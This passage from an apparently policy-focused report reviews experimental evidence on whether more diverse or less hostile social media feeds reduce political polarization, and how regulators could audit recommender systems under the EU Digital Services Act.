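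The index includes a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings shrank by 0.97 degrees. Levy reports that the gap had grown by 3.83 degrees between 1996 and 2016, so the decrease equals about five years of growth. Later researchers used a benchmark of 0.6 degrees a year, which makes it equal to about a year and a half. These comparisons make a small effect easier to picture, but they depend heavily on the years chosen.

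A longer trial found something similar. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. It compared five new ranking systems with the platforms' own. The one closest to a diversity rule, "Add News", inserted posts from 95 credible, politically varied news sources until news made up to 15% of the feed. Add News reduced affective polarization by 0.044 standard deviations.

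The trial tested five rankers on ten main outcomes, so a few individual results would probably be statistically significant by chance. Add News also chose outlets for their accuracy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of varied news from that of accurate news. But chance is a less likely explanation because the Add News result resembles Levy's in direction and size, even though the two experiments used different methods six years apart. Another ranker replaced political posts with surprising ones, in which liberals took positions usually associated with conservatives or the reverse. On its own, it had no significant effect on polarization.

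Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in affective polarization, even though their sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. However, they changed exposure to posts of every kind, most of them nonpolitical, while Levy and Stray's team added news. Perhaps reading opponents' arguments makes people dislike them a little less, while seeing more of their nonpolitical posts does not.

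### Policy opinions

The experiment that critics of diverse feeds cite most often is *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers offered regular Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages. The researchers measured opinions with ten policy questions on a seven-point scale.

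Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than the control group, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. So exposure to opposing views did not bring either party's supporters closer to the other side.

Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. Their method gives a bigger number for any stricter definition of compliance, so this estimate doesn't show that paying closer attention made people react more strongly. The safer figure is 0.12 points, the average effect for all 316 Republicans with an offer. The method assumes that only those who complied changed their minds, so it divides that average by the share who complied. For example, 121 of the 316 answered some of the questions correctly, so the estimate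 for them is 0.12 ÷ (121/316) = 0.31.

Later work suggests that backfire is uncommon. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that even extreme news produced few such "boomerang" effects. Levy found no effect of outlets' slant on opinions in either direction. The source of the content may explain part of the difference, since *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets, while Bail's team used opinion leaders. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that political elites are more polarized than ordinary voters, and that some Republicans may have been reacting against elites as such. A platform that met a diversity rule by adding posts from the most combative politicians might therefore do more harm than one that added ordinary reporting.

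Liu and colleagues found only small and inconsistent effects on opinions. In three of their experiments, the slanted recommendations significantly changed the policy views of just two groups, both in the same experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme moved opinions no more than the others.

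Social media can change political opinions. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some participants could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos, and this group watched an average of 11 to 15 videos by each creator. Around the election, the group's policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those of people paid to follow non-political creators.

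These participants got more of one side, so the study did not test diversity. It does show that sustained attention can change opinions, and the effects appeared larger among people who initially disagreed with the creators. Creators who rarely discussed politics changed policy views about as much as those who discussed it constantly, and their followers trusted them more. A football fan might therefore take the case against the pension plan more seriously from a retired player than from a party spokesman.

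### Knowledge and trust

Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a much larger change in what people watched. They paid 304 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and compared them with 459 who kept to their usual viewing. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September 2020, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. CJR (2022) reports that 92% of the original pool called themselves Republicans and that the researchers regularly quizzed the CNN group on what it had seen.

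Broockman and Kalla report in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* that the viewers learned from CNN and became more moderate. They attribute this to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains as networks choosing what to report by whether it helps their side. A Fox viewer who switches to CNN therefore learns about events Fox left out and hears new opinions about familiar ones. Counting the positions in a debate would miss this kind of diversity, because people can't weigh an argument about an event they've never heard of.

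Adding news to a feed didn't have the same effect. Stray and colleagues showed participants five recent political headlines, including two they had altered to be false, and asked which events had really happened. People with Add News did no better than the control group. The test may have been too crude, since five widely reported headlines can't cover what someone learns from months of posts. News posts are also easy to scroll past, whereas the CNN viewers had to pay attention to do well in the quizzes. Chmel and colleagues, who also used paid quizzes, found that political knowledge increased.

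Trust can mean trust in the media or trust in other people. Liu and colleagues found no reliable effect of slanted recommendations on media trust. Peterson and Kagalwala are more hopeful in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*. They find that partisans are hostile to the other side's news outlets but rarely encounter them, and argue that contact can correct inaccurate stereotypes. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether most people can be trusted, and found that this trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, averaged across all five rankers, including those that did nothing to diversify sources.

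### Why one outcome can move without the others

Levy models how people can warm to their opponents without agreeing with them. In the model, everyone's opinion is a weighted average of several beliefs, and the parties weight those beliefs differently. A person works out what position a party should hold, given its priorities and the facts as she sees them. The further the party's actual position is from that one, the more unreasonable the party seems to her.

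Suppose a reader supports raising the pension age. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates the strain on the budget at 8 and the hardship for manual workers at 2. Her own weights are 0.9 for the budget and 0.1 for hardship, and the opposition's are 0.2 and 0.8. Hardship counts against the plan:

her opinion = 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7.0

what the opposition should think = 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0

The opposition's actual position is −4, so it looks 4 points more hostile to the plan than the facts justify. Then her feed shows her several articles about builders with ruined knees, and she raises her estimate of the hardship to 6:

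her opinion = 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.6

what the opposition should think = 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.2

She still supports the plan almost as strongly, but the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 0.8. She now understands why someone who cares more about manual workers would oppose it.

This fits Levy's results, though it doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way. It also suggests that opinions should change when people learn something about a matter they already care about. If the articles had persuaded the reader that the budget was healthy, her own support would have collapsed. CNN's reports may have moderated Fox viewers because some of the missing facts concerned things they cared about. People can also learn new facts without anything else changing, if those facts concern something that neither they nor the other party gives much weight.

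### What can a null result show?

A finding of "no effect" means little without knowing how much the researchers changed, and these experiments differed enormously in that respect:

| Trial | People | Duration | Change in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes | In the main experiments, three of four recommendations from the last video's side instead of two |
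| Bail and colleagues | 1,239 analysed | One month | An account reposting 24 opposing messages a day |
| Broockman and Kalla | 763 | One month | 5.8 hours of CNN a week |
| Levy | 37,492 recruited | Two months | An offer of four outlets |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | Three months | Like-minded posts cut by about a third |
| Chmel and colleagues | 4,716 | Five months | Five progressive creators |
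| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 across all rankers | Up to six months | With Add News, news as up to 15% of the feed |

The treatment that Nyhan and colleagues tested only slightly changed the political content people saw. The control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, about 55 of them from the other side, while the treated group saw 255, about 71 of them from the other side. If 7% of those 16 extra posts were political, as in the median user's feed, people saw about one more political post a day from the other side. By contrast, the CNN viewers spent about 25 hours over the month with the other side's news.

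The Facebook result counts against the strongest claims for diversity. Levy calculated that if people saw equal amounts of news from both sides on Facebook, the thermometer gap would shrink by 3.76 degrees, almost the whole increase since 1996, but advised caution about this figure. Nyhan and colleagues moved feeds much of the way towards that balance, though for posts in general rather than just news. Among posts from sources with a clear leaning, the other side's share rose from 28% to 44%. If balance alone did what Levy's calculation suggests, some effect should have appeared. A platform that only rebalanced its sources would probably change attitudes very little.

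Liu and colleagues don't rule out that months or years of slanted videos would change people, but they note that many experiments have found effects after only a minute or two of persuasive material. Their own participants did respond to which side the first video took. Nyhan and colleagues couldn't remove the effects of earlier years on Facebook, though the results were no different for newer users. They add that people may be especially hard to persuade during a bitter presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded exposure, so their result doesn't show that increasing it would be harmless.

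Adding news from the other side can make people slightly less hostile to their political opponents, by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Changing the mix of content in a feed has hardly changed policy opinions. Larger changes in belief have come from experiments that paid people for their attention, which no diversity rule does.

### What would change if everyone's feed changed?

In the Facebook trial, about one in 20,000 American users had an altered feed, and their friends kept posting as before. A law would change everyone's feed at once, and because people affect each other, its effects could differ from those in the trial.

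Suppose a more varied feed lowers someone's polarization by 0.03 standard deviations if nobody else's feed changes. Suppose also that people move 0.4 of the way with the average change around them. Under a law, the total effect x must satisfy:

x = 0.03 + 0.4x

so x = 0.05, two-thirds more than the trial would measure. If people instead reacted against each other, with −0.4 in place of 0.4, the effect would be only 0.021. These numbers are invented, but an individual-level trial can't tell the two cases apart. Stray and colleagues expect the spillovers to help, because related experiments found that less polarized users like and share less polarizing content. They add that their extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones kept showing the usual feeds.

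Effects on what creators make are even harder to detect. If platforms had to show more opposing views, creators would make videos to fill the new slots. Some might explain the other side's case well, while others might make the angriest videos that still counted as opposing. Both treated and control users could see the new videos, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect, however many people took part. Researchers would have to compare whole countries or regions, or study a rule that took effect in some places before others.

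None of these experiments measured the effect of a legal mandate. The researchers chose the opposing material themselves or worked with established outlets, and they wanted the treatment to work. A company under a diversity rule would choose the material that reduced engagement the least. People might also react differently if they knew the government had ordered the change, particularly those who already thought the platform was biased against them. An estimate from a browser extension may be too low, because it leaves out spillovers and phone use, or too high, because a platform would comply less sincerely. The trials don't show which error is larger.

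### Diversity for informed choice

Many people want diverse feeds for reasons that have little to do with polarization. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* traces one of these reasons to democratic theorists such as Robert Dahl, who thought that hearing opposing arguments gives citizens an "enlightened understanding" of public questions. On this view, a voter makes a better decision after hearing the case against a policy she supports, even if she still supports it, just as a court should hear the defence even if it would convict anyway. Bengani and colleagues quote research in which news readers said they wanted to come across views they didn't quite understand.

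Most of the null results don't count against this argument. If a reader learns why some people oppose the pension plan and still supports it, the rule has informed them even though it hasn't reduced polarization. Even the shift among Republicans in Bail's experiment is not necessarily a failure by this standard, since they may have understood the opposing arguments and found them weak. They may also have dismissed those arguments without thinking about them, and their answers to the policy questions don't show which happened.

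Add News raised neither knowledge of the headlines nor people's opinion of the platforms. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because the added posts were unpleasant or displaced ones they valued. Advocates of informed choice can accept the lack of learning if they think citizens are owed only the opportunity to hear other views, but if they want citizens to be better informed, they still need evidence that varied exposure achieves this.

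A headline quiz is a poor way to get that evidence because it only tests whether people know what happened. A better test would be to ask the football fan to explain why builders want to retire early in terms a builder would accept, which she could do and still vote for the government.

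## Do other changes to ranking reduce polarization more than diversity does?

Adding varied news to feeds has made people only slightly less hostile to their political opponents. The tone of posts may matter more than which side they come from, since a feed could draw equally on both sides and still consist entirely of insults. Researchers have therefore tried ranking hostile posts lower, switching the recommender off, and promoting posts that both sides approve of.

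### Moving hostile posts down

Ranking by predicted engagement seems to make feeds more hostile. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the recommender would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The recommender's tweets expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents, and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their own opponents. Users said they valued the recommender's political tweets less than the chronological ones.

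Ranking posts by what people say they want could make feeds more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell mostly because tweets from the other side dropped out. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The results were better when the researchers broke ties between tweets a user wanted equally by favoring the less hostile ones.

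*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test of how hostile posts affect polarization. It is a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025. The researchers changed the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which picked out the political posts and checked them for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About a third of political posts were hostile, or about a tenth of all posts in the feeds.

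In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far enough down the treated group's feeds that participants saw 91% fewer of them. Afterwards, the treated group rated the opposing party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-degree feeling thermometer than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added about eleven hostile posts a day that matched each participant's own politics, and ratings of the opposing party's supporters fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79).

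Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, and nobody checked whether their warmer feelings lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry and sad while scrolling, and that difference had faded by the final survey.

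The second experiment suggests that tone matters separately from the mix of sources. It gave people more posts from their own side, and they came to like the other side less. Nyhan and colleagues had reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, regardless of tone, and found no change. Perhaps like-minded posts increase dislike mainly when they attack someone.

But the two trials also differed greatly in how many posts they changed. Piccardi's participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so the extension removed roughly 15 hostile political posts per person each day. The Facebook trial added about one political post a day from the other side.

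### Switching the recommender off

A chronological feed is one simple way for a platform to offer the non-profiling option that EU law requires. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 American election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

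The Facebook feeds therefore improved in tone and mix, but neither affective nor issue polarization changed significantly over three months. Guess and colleagues also found that people spent much less time on the platforms, which would have weakened any effect of the content.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the recommender's "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Switching the recommender on or off didn't change affective polarization.

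People who switched from the chronological feed to the recommender moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policy and current events, about as far as Republicans moved in Bail's Twitter experiment. Switching the recommender off had no detectable effect on the views of people who had been using it.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. The recommender showed more posts from conservatives and from political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial, about a quarter of the sample, may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But if the accounts people follow are the explanation, users who opt out still follow the accounts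 the recommender led them to, so they don't get the feed they would have had without it.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes items that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) argues that such systems should increase understanding and trust across divides while leaving room for "productive conflict". The software identifies groups that tend to disagree, estimates how each group responds to an item, and ranks it higher when opposing groups approve of it.

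The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks items by their lowest approval in any group. Suppose two posts discuss the plan to raise the pension age, and a platform has equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the plan:

| | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post mocking the plan's opponents | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
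| Post explaining who would be exempt | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |

Ranking by average approval puts the mockery first, while max-min agreement puts the explanation first.

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, uses a more elaborate version. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. X doesn't need to know their politics because, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the software infers viewpoints from how people vote. It looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in this formula:

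predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how generous one rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. If both are on the same side, the product of the f terms is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i(note), is the approval that shared viewpoints can't explain. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses i(note) to decide whether to publish a note, with a threshold of 0.40.

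Suppose 180 raters belong to one camp, with f = 1, and 20 belong to the other, with f = −1. All are equally generous, so i(rater) is 0 for each of them. A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one counts as 0, and μ is 0.2.

| | Helpful ratings, large camp | Helpful ratings, small camp | Helpful ratings overall | f(note) | i(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
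| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

Until February 2022, X used a majority rule to decide which notes to show. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, reconstruct it with a threshold of 84% helpful ratings. Under that rule, X would show the partisan note but not the bridging note. The current formula reverses both decisions, and the large camp can't change that by recruiting more members who vote the same way.

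This method avoids one danger of a viewpoint mandate, because no official has to list the viewpoints that count. But X's model has only one line of disagreement. If that line runs between left and right, the formula could treat a note about pensions as a bridge because both parties' supporters approve of it, even though most manual workers reject it.

Agreement across camps is also hard to get. According to Bertani and colleagues, only about 13% of posts for which someone writes a note ever display one. The note appears 26 hours after the post on average, whereas half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes never got enough agreement to appear.

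The new rule may have made the volunteers less partisan. Bertani and colleagues compared ratings from the months before and after the switch, and found that a measure of how cleanly volunteers split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. It also fell among people who contributed in both periods. But the study had no control group, and much else about the platform may have changed. It also did not measure whether people who read the notes feel any differently about their opponents.

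Stray and colleagues tested bridging in feeds as one of the five rankers in their six-month trial. A language model estimated how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranker replaced political posts with ones that scored at least 3 for both. It had no significant effect on affective polarization. The team hadn't systematically checked the model's estimates against real people's reactions, so the problem could be bridging itself or inaccurate estimates.

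### Which change works best?

The fairest comparison is among those five rankers, because the same survey measured each of them against the same control group:

| What the ranker did | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added news from credible, politically varied sources | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
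| Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Promoted constructive posts only | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Replaced political posts with ones predicted to please both parties | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |

Adding varied news and demoting hostile posts reduced polarization equally well. The intervals overlap so much that even the difference between the top and bottom rows could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting some kinds of post, as well as promoting constructive ones, may be important for reducing polarization. Of the two rankers that promoted constructive posts, only the one that also demoted hostile posts had a significant effect, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other.

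The feeling thermometer allows a rougher comparison with other trials. Levy's offer of outlets from the other side reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about one degree among those who accepted. The five rankers reduced it by an average of 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the opposing party, but if people's ratings of their own party stayed the same, the gap shrank by 2.11 degrees. One standard deviation of the gap in Stray's sample was about 35 degrees, so the three effects are about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06 standard deviations.

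Removing hostile posts therefore has the largest estimated effect, but its confidence interval easily includes the other two estimates. The trials also differ in ways that favour removal. Piccardi's team recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, removed nearly all the hostile posts and measured the result the next day. Levy offered people a few outlets and surveyed them two months later.

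The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party can shrink because they warm to the other party or because they cool towards their own. Stray's participants did both, slightly and by about the same amount. Someone who wants citizens to respect their opponents would care only about the warmer feelings towards the other party.

Other results can't be placed on the scale. Milli's users said how each tweet made them feel about their opponents, which may be weak evidence of their attitudes a week later. Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization with party loyalty in their main index, which barely changed. Stray and colleagues also cite a review of attempts to reduce partisan hostility that found an average effect of 5.4 degrees, much larger than any of these. Most of those attempts were single sessions, though, whereas a ranking change can run indefinitely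 for every user. The review also expressed doubt that the effects would last or that the methods could reach many people.

### Gaming a hostility or approval score

A regulator who targeted hostility instead of diversity would still need a proxy. Under Piccardi's definition, a post that expresses only three of the eight attitudes doesn't count as hostile, however vicious it is. The model processes only text, so it might miss an insult in a picture, and Stray's extension did not move posts without text. Platforms could game a limit on the share of hostile posts even more easily. If the software scored only political posts, a platform could improve its figures by classifying fewer posts as political.

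Some classifiers measure the wrong thing even when no one is trying to game them. Stray and colleagues planned to promote comments that showed nuance, but dropped their nuance classifier after discovering that it mostly responded to length. A legal target based on that classifier would have rewarded people for writing longer comments. The researchers also dropped a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts.

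Ranking by cross-group approval brings back the cooking videos, since supporters and opponents of the pension plan may like them equally. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found a related problem using data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the top-ranked websites, but could also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest that the ranking may need to account for topic. A platform could, for example, compare posts about pensions only with each other. Stray's bridging ranker avoided the cooking videos by replacing political posts only with other political posts.

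Raters can exploit an approval score too. New contributors to Community Notes earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. Bertani and colleagues point out that "Not Helpful" is often the easier rating to give, because one obvious flaw justifies it, while a careful "Helpful" requires checking the note's sources. They suggest this is one reason the negative share of interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39% after the switch. Coordinated rating is another known risk, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes some of the safeguards X has added, including software that looks for cliques of raters.

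Platforms may resist some of these changes less than others. In Stray's trial, demoting hostile posts increased time on X by about half a minute a day and reduced time on Facebook by slightly less, but total time across the three sites didn't change significantly. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in engagement. The ranker designed to favor posts that please both parties reduced overall time by 0.3 minutes a day, so a company forced to use it would have more reason to look for a way to comply that reduced use less.

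### Would calmer feeds suppress protest?

Suppose a builder writes that the government's supporters would happily work him to death, that nobody should believe their figures, that no party should make a deal with them and that he will never drink with any of them again. His post could easily count as expressing dislike, distrust, opposition to cooperation and social distance, four of Piccardi's eight attitudes. It is also a protest by someone the pension plan would hurt, and supporters of the critical model of democracy would want it in the feed with its anger intact.

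Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* makes the general objection in response to Aviv Ovadya, who proposed bridging-based ranking. Bridging can disadvantage protesters more than a hostility classifier does, because they may need approval from the people they are criticising. Even polite campaigners for women's suffrage would have done badly under such a rule.

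Stray and colleagues say they want these systems to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not to enforce consensus. That aim is reasonable, but a classifier that demotes a third of political posts must also demote some that aren't destructive. Piccardi's trial found no significant difference between the parties in how users responded to the calmer feed. That is reassuring about one kind of bias, but it doesn't show that the classifier treated both parties' speech equally, or treated protesters the same as people in power.

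Defenders can also point out that the present ranking isn't neutral. It already affects which protests people see, and Milli's audit suggests that it favours angry posts that users don't especially want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. This is a good argument for changing the ranking, but it doesn't settle who should choose the replacement. Ovadya proposes letting the people affected by the ranking decide, though a majority could still choose rules that bury a minority's complaints.

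A platform could protect more protest by demoting only support for violence or for undemocratic practices, without demoting the builder's post. But this might remove much of the benefit. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings towards the other party: dislike of its supporters, opposition to cooperating with it, and biased judgements of political facts. All three are common in ordinary political argument, and the builder's post contains at least two of them.

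## How can a regulator check what a recommender shows?

Somebody outside the company has to find out what users saw, whether a rule targets variety, hostility or approval from both sides. This is easy for television, because Arcom could watch the same CNews programmes as everyone else. A recommender produces a different feed for each user, and normally only that user and the platform see it.

### What platforms report

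The simplest source is the platform itself. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) examined the latest risk assessments and audits under the DSA, though some had not appeared by 1 December. Child safety dominated the documents. Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents only compare the companies' work with the risks that the DSA lists, and don't establish whether the companies keep users safe.

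Child safety also shows that an outside audit can be useful when the auditor has specific guidance to apply. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their procedures with them. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant for the second year in a row. Equally specific guidance on variety in feeds would give an auditor firmer grounds for a negative opinion.

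Figures that platforms report can be hard to interpret. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. If a platform announced that its feeds had become 20% more diverse, outsiders would need to know how it calculated diversity, for which users, and how far down the feed. Platforms can calculate such figures for every user, whereas outsiders have only samples, but nobody can verify the figures without other evidence.

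### Test accounts and donated data

Outsiders can create test accounts and have software operate them. Suppose a regulator sets up forty accounts on a video app. All of them give the same age and city and watch the same football clips, but twenty also watch every video in favour of the pension plan, and the other twenty watch every video against it. If the two groups' feeds differ consistently after a week, the recommender is almost certainly responding to what they watched. One account in each group wouldn't be enough, because platforms constantly run experiments on their users, and one of those could cause the difference. Bits of Freedom had this problem when it tested Meta's apps.

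A regulator can learn much less from test accounts about what real people see than about how the app responds to particular behaviour. Hardly anyone finishes every political video, and a new account has no friends or years of past behaviour. The regulator could conclude that the app narrows the feed of someone who acts like the test account, but couldn't tell how many people do.

Data donation avoids that problem because real users let researchers collect their feeds. The browser extensions in Piccardi's and Stray's trials could read feeds as well as re-rank them. Donated data can also include clicks, so researchers can compare what people saw with what they chose. But people who never think about algorithms are unlikely to install an extension, and recruiting more volunteers doesn't correct this bias. Extensions like Stray's also miss whatever people see on their phones. If users donate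 only their viewing history, researchers can't see what they scrolled past.

Researchers used to get some data directly from platforms, but X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Even a complete collection of public posts would mainly measure supply diversity, because it wouldn't record which posts the recommender showed to whom.

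### Researcher access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA could provide a record of what a recommender shows. It gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply to the platform for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12), but a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, must vet them under Article 40(4) before they can get other data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The project must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them. Those risks include harm to pluralism, so a study of one-sided feeds should qualify.

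The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) contains the detailed rules. Its examples of data that researchers may request include individual users' histories of what they saw and how they responded, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of platforms' own experiments. With these, researchers could check whether opposing views reached the top of people's feeds and whether anyone clicked on them. They could also see how the changes platforms tested affected variety.

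The coordinator in the country where the platform is established has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The platform can then ask for amendments or mediation. Commercial concerns may justify stricter security, but they aren't automatic grounds for refusal. Much of the work falls to Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, published its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

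These rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025). A researcher who applied that day could have expected a decision by about the end of February 2026. But by mid-September 2026, coordinators had not approved any application under Article 40(4), according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval. A study that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each.

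Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described the catalogues so far as highly superficial, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to ask for. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that because the law does not define "data", platforms can interpret it narrowly, as ready-made sets of aggregated figures. Such figures would be of little use for judging individual feeds.

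Under Article 40, regulators can request data for official supervision without waiting for researchers, and very large platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A regulator could therefore ask for a random sample of feeds, which would avoid the bias of a volunteer sample.

### How many users and items?

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new rule has raised opposing views from 20% to 25% of the political items in people's feeds. It takes one sample of users before the rule and another afterwards. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none. If every item were independent of the others, each sample would need:

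n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 items

But items in one person's feed resemble each other. If someone's first ten political posts all agree with her, the eleventh probably will too, so it adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by:

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of items per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's items are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). With an invented ρ of 0.2, the regulator would need approximately:

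| Political items per user | Items in each sample | Users in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 10 | 3,050 | 305 |
| 50 | 11,800 | 235 |
| 500 | 110,000 | 220 |

Collecting 500 items per user instead of 50 reduces the number of users needed by only about 15, so the regulator should spend its money on recruiting more users. Collecting 50 political items from each user would take about three days at 19 political posts a day, roughly the rate in Nyhan's Facebook trial. Following the same users before and after the rule takes effect would reduce the number needed, because their stable habits would largely cancel out.

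An average over 235 users can hide what happens to those with the narrowest feeds. To detect a five-point change among the narrowest fifth, the regulator would need about 235 users from that group, which means sampling nearly 1,200 in total. It should also avoid choosing the group by users' scores in the first sample. Some feeds look narrow for a few days by chance, and they would look more varied the next time even if the rule had no effect.

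Logé prefers a minimum for each user to an average, but a minimum is even harder to check. Estimating one user's share of opposing views to within five percentage points takes about 246 political items, or roughly two weeks of posts at the same rate.

These calculations account only for chance error. Mislabelled viewpoints usually make a real change look smaller, so the true numbers would be higher. The news can also change between the two samples. If the opposition publishes its own pension plan in the meantime, feeds may include more opposing views even if the rule has no effect, so the regulator would need a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect.

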